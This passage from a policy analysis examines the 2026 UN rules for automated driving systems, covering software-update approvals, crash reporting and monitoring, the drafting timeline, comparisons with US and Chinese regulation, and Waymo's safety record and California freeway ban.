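The Alliance also says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR expects, but it gives no evidence for this. Germany has already approved automated cars under Regulation 157, although for a much narrower task. Still, there are signs that capacity is a problem. A recent workshop on wider use of virtual testing in UN rules discussed a British and Commission proposal based on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants had still not settled what qualifications authorities and their testing organisations would need.

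Mutual recognition makes a weak authority more dangerous. At GRVA's January 2026 session, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 also apply to authorities that receive approvals from elsewhere. The UK replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This spares small countries from hiring simulation experts they would rarely use, but it also means some countries will accept cars without having anyone who could spot a poor assessment.

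GRVA has since set up a workshop where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop's aims include exchanging interpretations and best practices, which should help inexperienced authorities. However, its joint secretaries, OICA and the TÜV Association, represent vehicle manufacturers and testing organisations respectively, and both groups have a commercial interest in how the rules work.

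Despite its objections, the Alliance urged the United States to vote for the GTR, saying it could reduce differences between national rules and open foreign markets to American technology. A yes vote was also fairly low risk for its members, because the Alliance can contest each disputed clause again if NHTSA writes domestic rules.

### One update, from the developer to the car

Suppose an authority has approved a car that drives itself on motorways in dry weather and daylight. The manufacturer then writes an update that lets the car do this in rain and darkness too.

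Regulation 156, the UN rule on software updates, requires the manufacturer to have a certified software update management system. Before releasing an update, the company must assess and record whether it affects an approved system or changes anything on which the approval depends. It must also tell owners what will change and make sure that cars can install the update safely. Adding rain and darkness to the operational design domain clearly affects the approval, because the authority assessed that domain.

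The company therefore has to notify the authority that granted the original approval. Under the usual procedure in UN Regulations, the authority can record a minor revision, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has separate sections on software identification and on extending an approval. The authority makes the final decision, but the company first decides whether a change needs to be referred to it.

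The ADS rules determine what evidence the authority should see. The manufacturer has to revise the safety case, since evidence that its sensors work on a dry afternoon does not show that they work in spray at night. The documented limits of the simulation tools are useful here because, if the company validated its simulator only for dry roads, a million simulated kilometres in the rain prove little. The assessor might then ask for a confirmatory test in heavy rain, at the edge of the new domain.

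Other countries generally have to accept an extended approval, as they do the original, so their authorities may want advance notice. In a related debate about lane-keeping approvals that cover several territories, one proposal would have given receiving authorities at least 30 days' notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA opposed making this notice mandatory but supported sharing safety documents and lists of the territories covered.

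After the extension, cars already sold keep their old software, which is limited to dry conditions and daylight, until they receive the update. National law governs changes to registered vehicles. Regulation 156 uses a software identification number that an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. A smaller update can leave the number unchanged, so an inspector cannot detect every change in how a car drives from the number alone.

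Updates are harder to judge when they change the car's behaviour but not the conditions in which it drives. For instance, a company might retrain the neural network that recognises pedestrians and improve its overall performance but make it worse at spotting wheelchair users. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, argue that software updates change behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

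It can be unclear whether even a move to a new city counts as a change that matters. In October 2026, the UK included "area of operation" in a list of terms that the ADS rules leave undefined, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance on the safety case refers to situations with "no new behaviours", and WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed adding new traffic densities and new types of moving object. These could become useful tests of when a change matters. But in May the drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work, so the adopted rules have left that question open.

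### Frozen specifications or unreviewed changes?

The Alliance says extensive documentation can "freeze specifications", complicate releases and slow the frequent revisions that improve an ADS. It asks that small changes to the operational design domain not require full recertification. The UN procedure already partly meets this request, because an authority can extend an approval without starting again.

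The Alliance's fear of delay is most convincing when an update fixes a fault. If cars are misreading a sign at roadworks, they will keep misreading it while the paperwork is done. But an update can also put the same new mistake into thousands of cars overnight. Neither the Alliance nor its critics give figures for how often either problem occurs, and the Alliance notes that, according to the GTR's preamble, quantitative data on costs are lacking.

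Consumer Reports regards documentation as a way to keep safety claims true while software changes. AAMVA wants clear procedures for handling updates and wider operating domains, and suggests periodic audits or renewals of the safety management system instead of a single initial review. Ahsan and colleagues report that Pennsylvania lets an approval continue indefinitely unless there is a material change, and requires a new application when the developer expands the operating domain. A similar approach could work for the UN rules if they defined a material change by its effect on driving rather than by the amount of code altered, since changing one number could make a car follow others too closely.

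In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, in which authorities would oversee how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid AI tests for individual products and the re-approval of model updates. Companies could fix faults quickly, but the changes whose effects are hardest to predict would lose an outside check unless authorities sampled the updates.

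The same month, Japan raised a related problem with some newer systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan noted that these end-to-end systems make it difficult to see why the car made a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. The proposed explanation of the collision clause depends on finding that root cause. A company might show that a retrained model no longer crashes in a particular test without knowing why the earlier version crashed, and an assessor would then have little reason to expect the fix to work elsewhere. Japan has proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments.

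### Who investigates after the sale?

Monitoring cars on the road should catch some of what the approval process missed, but only if manufacturers report enough information. Consumer Reports asks for the distance driven in automated mode as well as the number of crashes, which would let regulators calculate crash rates. It also wants manufacturers to report whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether it had asked a person to take over and whether it had used remote assistance.

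The Alliance thinks the GTR already makes too many incidents reportable. An incident could meet its injury threshold, "medical attention", if someone gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and its towing threshold if minor sensor damage makes the car undrivable. These objections to the definitions are fair, but they don't justify reporting less about serious crashes. The Commission has since proposed measurable criteria for reportable events, including thresholds for the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has described the adopted definition of a critical occurrence as logically inconsistent.

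The Commission also wants indicators that reveal danger before a crash. It presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are promising, but automated cars may crash in different ways from human drivers, and a system that always keeps a safe distance could still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

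ETSC also objects that the EU has no agency to collect crash data on these cars and investigate what went wrong. Supporters of the ADS rules can answer that manufacturers must now monitor their cars and report to authorities, which is an improvement on relying on approval alone. But the manufacturer still supplies most of the data and the first explanation of its own crash. The authority that receives the report may also have approved the car, in which case it has its own reputation to protect.

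An EU agency could compare crashes across countries and manufacturers, and it would not be investigating cars it had approved itself. AAMVA has a broader proposal for an international database of incidents, traffic violations and software updates. Either would need detailed data, and the Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing it. A database would make patterns easier to find, but investigators would still have to examine damaged cars.

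Authorities also need a clear way to act on evidence of safety problems. Manufacturers may be able to disable an automated feature remotely, but the UK points out that the adopted rules do not provide for recording when this happens. The Commission has proposed emergency plans for fleet-wide failures and explicitly linking monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. With that link, if an authority learned that cars were braking late in the rain, it would have to reconsider whether to accept the safety case for driving in those conditions.

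## Are the UN rules too slow, and have they fallen behind the US and China?

Companies in the United States and China were running about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). WP.29 adopted its first rules for driverless vehicles about six months later.

Whether that makes the UN late depends on whether we compare legal permission, deployment or safety requirements. Europe's problem is mostly that its laws do not let companies sell or operate driverless cars and that few of them are on its roads. America's is that driverless cars are on the road without binding rules written for automated driving.

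### From the first discussions to the vote

In UNECE's press briefing *Regulating autonomous vehicles* (2024), GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, said WP.29 began technical discussions of automated driving in 2014. Canada's representative said the ADS rules grew out of work that began about a decade before 2026 in separate groups on intelligent transport systems and automatic steering, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GRVA was created in June 2018, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

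| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | WP.29 holds its first technical discussions |
| June 2018 | GRVA begins |
| 2019 | Preparatory work on ADS begins |
| 2020 | WP.29 adopts Regulation 157 |
| June 2022 | WP.29 gives the expert groups on ADS two more years |
| 2024 | WP.29 adopts guidelines on ADS, and drafting of the rules begins |
| January 2026 | GRVA adopts both drafts |
| 24 June 2026 | WP.29 adopts the UN Regulation and the GTR |
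| 30 July 2026 | The objection period for the UN Regulation begins |
| End of January 2027 | Earliest date on which the UN Regulation can take effect |

Sources disagree about when the rules take effect, apparently because some treat two instruments as one. UN News reported that they would enter into force in roughly a month, while Guichard told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. The UN Regulation cannot take effect within a month because it has a six-month objection period, during which more than one-fifth of the contracting parties could block it, according to the United Nations. The GTR has no such period, and All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported before the vote that it would take effect immediately. But the GTR has no force without national rules, so in early December 2026 neither instrument by itself obliges a manufacturer to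 do anything.

### The 2022 dispute over timing

Carmakers had wanted the rules sooner. In 2022 two expert groups under GRVA were doing the preparatory work, one on what an ADS must be able to do and the other on how to check it. *Vision of an ADS road map and related future activities at UNECE/GRVA* (2022), a paper by OICA and CLEPA that OICA's expert presented to GRVA that May, proposed a global certification scheme by the end of 2025. The expert argued that the technology was close to market, that legal uncertainty would delay it, and that national rules might diverge in the meantime. Canada's expert asked whether all of OICA's members wanted this date or only a few from one region. OICA replied that its 37 members, on every continent, agreed on it.

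WP.29 took up the proposal in June. The US representative, who co-chaired the requirements group, said the group wanted to continue until 2024 but did not plan to write rules then, because its documents would not be mature enough to turn into law. Canada's representative, a co-chair of the validation group, agreed and wanted the results to remain usable under both the 1958 and the 1998 Agreements. The group's Dutch co-chair accepted that a regulation was needed but preferred to learn more from tests and trials first.

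OICA thought two years were enough, one to finish the requirements and another to turn them into a GTR or a UN Regulation. It said the pace of the expert groups should not hold ADS back from the market. CLEPA added that some regions had already started legislating. WP.29 extended both groups' mandates by two years.

The argument resumed in September, when the industry presented CLEPA and OICA's *Views on regulatory activities related to Automated Driving* (2022). The Dutch co-chair said nobody had committed to the end of 2025 and that the validation group was unlikely to cover every use and vehicle category by then. Canada's co-chair told the industry to adapt its own timeline and suggested companies come to the group's meetings and explain how they handled safety before trials.

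In January 2023 OICA asked for a task force to plan the regulations. France shared some of its concerns, but Canada opposed a task force and the Netherlands said it would distract the expert groups. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Dutch co-chair also expected delays because the industry was not providing enough input. GRVA repeated that the groups' work was not yet mature enough for regulation.

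The carmakers' date was fairly realistic. GRVA adopted the drafts about three weeks after that date, WP.29 voted about six months after it, and manufacturers will first be able to get an approval about 13 months after it. The dispute also counts against the claim that manufacturers control WP.29, since they could not set its timetable. When GRVA adopted the drafts, OICA's representative praised it for finishing quickly.

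### Consensus or unsettled questions?

Most of the delay came before drafting began, so the formal procedure accounts for little of it. Roughly ten years passed between the first discussions and the start of drafting. Drafting then took about two years, and the objection period adds about seven months from the vote. During the ten years before drafting, WP.29 was also writing rules for driver assistance and Regulation 157.

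The objections in 2022 and 2023 were mostly about substance. The co-chairs said that the requirements were unfinished, that the methods did not yet cover every kind of vehicle, and that regulators lacked experience. The need for consensus made the rules harder to finish. One text had to suit both type approval and self-certification, and GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, called the mid-2026 target very ambitious because so many countries were involved. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time each cause added, and the two causes overlap because whether a text counts as "mature" depends partly on whether delegates agree on it.

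Two facts weaken the technical defence. First, the European Union had already adopted a regulation in 2022 that covered driverless shuttles in small series. The Commission expert who told GRVA about it called it a very good example of how to use GRVA's assessment method. The method was evidently mature enough for limited legislation, though perhaps not for a worldwide rule covering every vehicle category. Second, the extra years did not settle how to measure a competent and careful human driver. A regulation with the same gap could probably have been adopted earlier, although its audit and monitoring requirements might have been worse.

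### Ninety-two amendments

Many older regulations assume that a car has a driver and controls for that driver. A car without a steering wheel could therefore fail to get approval even if its ADS was good, so WP.29 had to revise these regulations too.

In November 2025, France's representative, speaking for the groups reviewing the amendments, warned that some might not be ready for the June 2026 session and offered to split them between the June and November sessions. WP.29 kept the June date, according to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). The Commission suggested that individual countries could send proposals straight to WP.29 if necessary. In December, the working party on passive safety adopted 18 proposals in one session.

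By June 2026 the groups had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to the status report in UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that the contracting parties adopted all 92. WP.29 can evidently move quickly once it commits to a date. But the rush may have left mistakes, since some proposals were still under review in March and France's representative had warned of small inconsistencies between texts from different working parties.

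The remaining work includes crash protection for one vehicle category, marker lamps for automated vehicles, and electromagnetic compatibility. The groups also concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own categories. GRVA has asked to give the group that drafted the ADS rules three more years, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States is behind on this task. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to its standards on gear displays, windscreen defrosting, wipers, tyre placards and brakes, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It has not finished any of them. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists eight such rulemakings, covering ten standards.

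Until they are finished, a company whose car does not meet every standard needs an exemption. Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). NHTSA now gives such exemptions conditions that it can change as the technology develops, because it found that fixed conditions took too long to write and went out of date.

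### Where the cars are

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). It has 13 operating areas in the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The IEA's figure of 8,000 robotaxis covers more than two dozen major cities in the United States and China combined, so it does not show which country has more. The fleets more than doubled during 2025, so the total has probably grown a lot since then.

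AutoTechInsight's *Europe's race to Level 4 robo-taxi market* contrasts Europe's mainly local pilot projects with commercial services in defined areas of the United States and China. The missing UN rule was more of an obstacle to expanding robotaxi services in Europe than to starting them. The EU's 2022 regulation already offered a route to approval, so OICA overstated the problem when it told GRVA in January 2023 that vehicles with ADS could not be on the road without regulations. But small-series approval limits how many vehicles of a type a manufacturer can sell, which suits a pilot better than a service on Waymo's scale.

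Rules that permit automated driving may not be enough to bring it into use, either. No carmaker used the full speed that Regulation 157 allowed after 2022. Guichard said that a few manufacturers were already "in the starting blocks" for the ADS rules, but also told Xinhua, in *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), that the next challenge was getting automated driving into real use.

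UN officials had partly misjudged the market. At the 2024 briefing, Dmitry Mariyasin, UNECE's deputy executive secretary, said that driverless vehicles were not yet scaling up, and Guichard noted that nobody sold a mass-produced Level 4 car. That was true of cars sold to the public, but robotaxi companies sell rides, so they could grow without selling cars. Guichard also said that WP.29 had its rules for electric and hydrogen vehicles ready when those vehicles reached the market, a standard the ADS rules did not meet.

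### Who has the safety requirements?

Companies deployed robotaxis in the United States without a federal safety standard specific to automated driving. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they could sell an automated car if it met the ordinary safety standards. States decide whether it may operate. The federal government says in its rulemaking agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), that there is "no uniform approach" to assessing how safely these vehicles perform and that companies face a patchwork of state laws.

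NHTSA announced only in March 2026 that it would begin writing performance requirements. A first request for comments was scheduled for October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The US requirements could then come two years after Regulation 185 takes effect.

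The United States is further ahead on reporting than the UN, whose monitoring requirements have not started yet. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. Its follow-up on crash reports of both kinds contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

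China is preparing a mandatory national standard. In June 2026 its industry ministry said it had finished the draft and was seeking final approval, according to TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*. The ministry says the standard covers the core of the GTR but goes into more detail. It sets separate requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, adds provisions on training users, and specifies standardised test scenarios.

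NHTSA wants something similar, because American law requires federal standards to be objective. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their cars comply. A safety case offers much less certainty, so both countries may add the fixed tests that WP.29 chose not to write.

China and the United States led the drafting of the GTR along with the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan, so it would be odd to say they had left the UN behind on requirements. China told GRVA that it was basing its national rules on the draft. The US co-chair was among those who said in 2022 that the work was not ready. The delay did little harm to American robotaxi companies at home because they did not need a UN rule to operate, whereas companies in type-approval countries needed some form of approval. There is no evidence that this difference influenced the American position.

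### What Waymo's record shows about caution

UN officials defend their pace on safety grounds. Mariyasin said in 2024 that all the regulations had to be in place before driverless vehicles could safely be on the streets, and that nobody yet knew whether the vehicles would be "more of a problem or more of a solution". Damm said after the 2026 vote that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety".

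Waymo's crash figures are the best evidence against waiting for the UN rules. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). If that is right, keeping the cars off the road until the rules were ready would have meant hundreds more injury crashes.

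Waymo has an interest in this comparison, but the IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026). The researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because some were duplicates or happened off public roads, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They then kept only those that a typical human driver would probably report to the police.

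The result also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. American law does not require these companies to report how far their cars drive, which makes their crash rates impossible to calculate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. If a country had one very safe operator and several dangerous ones, its regulator might struggle to tell them apart.

Waymo's record on freeways is the best evidence for caution. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas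 where it offered them. Earlier in the year, it had already suspended freeway driving and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, so the first fix evidently did not solve the problem.

Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. The incidents are compatible with Waymo's good crash record, because a low average crash rate can hide one situation that the cars handle badly. They also resemble the closed-lane failure that Thatcham predicted in 2020.

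The UN rules might not have caught this problem. An assessor could have asked for evidence about roadworks and run a confirmatory test with cones and a closed lane, but roadworks vary so much that a car might pass the test and still fail at the next site. California found the problem by monitoring cars on real roads, and could restrict freeway driving without taking Waymo off city streets. Monitoring therefore seems better than delaying deployment until every rule is finished, at least for an operator with Waymo's record. Regulators have little basis for the same confidence in a company that publishes no mileage.

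### What national law still decides

California acted through a state operating permit, and the UN rules do not replace such permits. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals, but each country still decides who may run a driverless service with the vehicle and where. Traffic law is also national or local, which is why Britain separately checks cars that have a UN approval.

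In the United States, responsibility is divided between levels of government. The association of state highway officials argues that the federal government should regulate vehicle design and performance, while states and localities keep the main authority over the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. The US vote for the GTR did not change this division. If NHTSA decides it cannot adopt the GTR, it need only notify WP.29 in writing and explain why.

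From March to May 2026, Canada consulted on whether winter highways, rural roads and mixed traffic posed risks that the global text might not cover, Vorano reports. Canada can address any such risks in its own standard, but that would sacrifice some of the uniformity that carmakers wanted.

Countries also set their own liability rules. Damm said in 2024 that WP.29 could help by requiring cars to store the data needed after a crash, but that responsibility was a matter for individual countries. The FIA wants countries to ensure that users are not held responsible while the system is driving. Without that protection, someone could buy a car with a valid UN approval and still face a claim for a crash it caused while driving itself.
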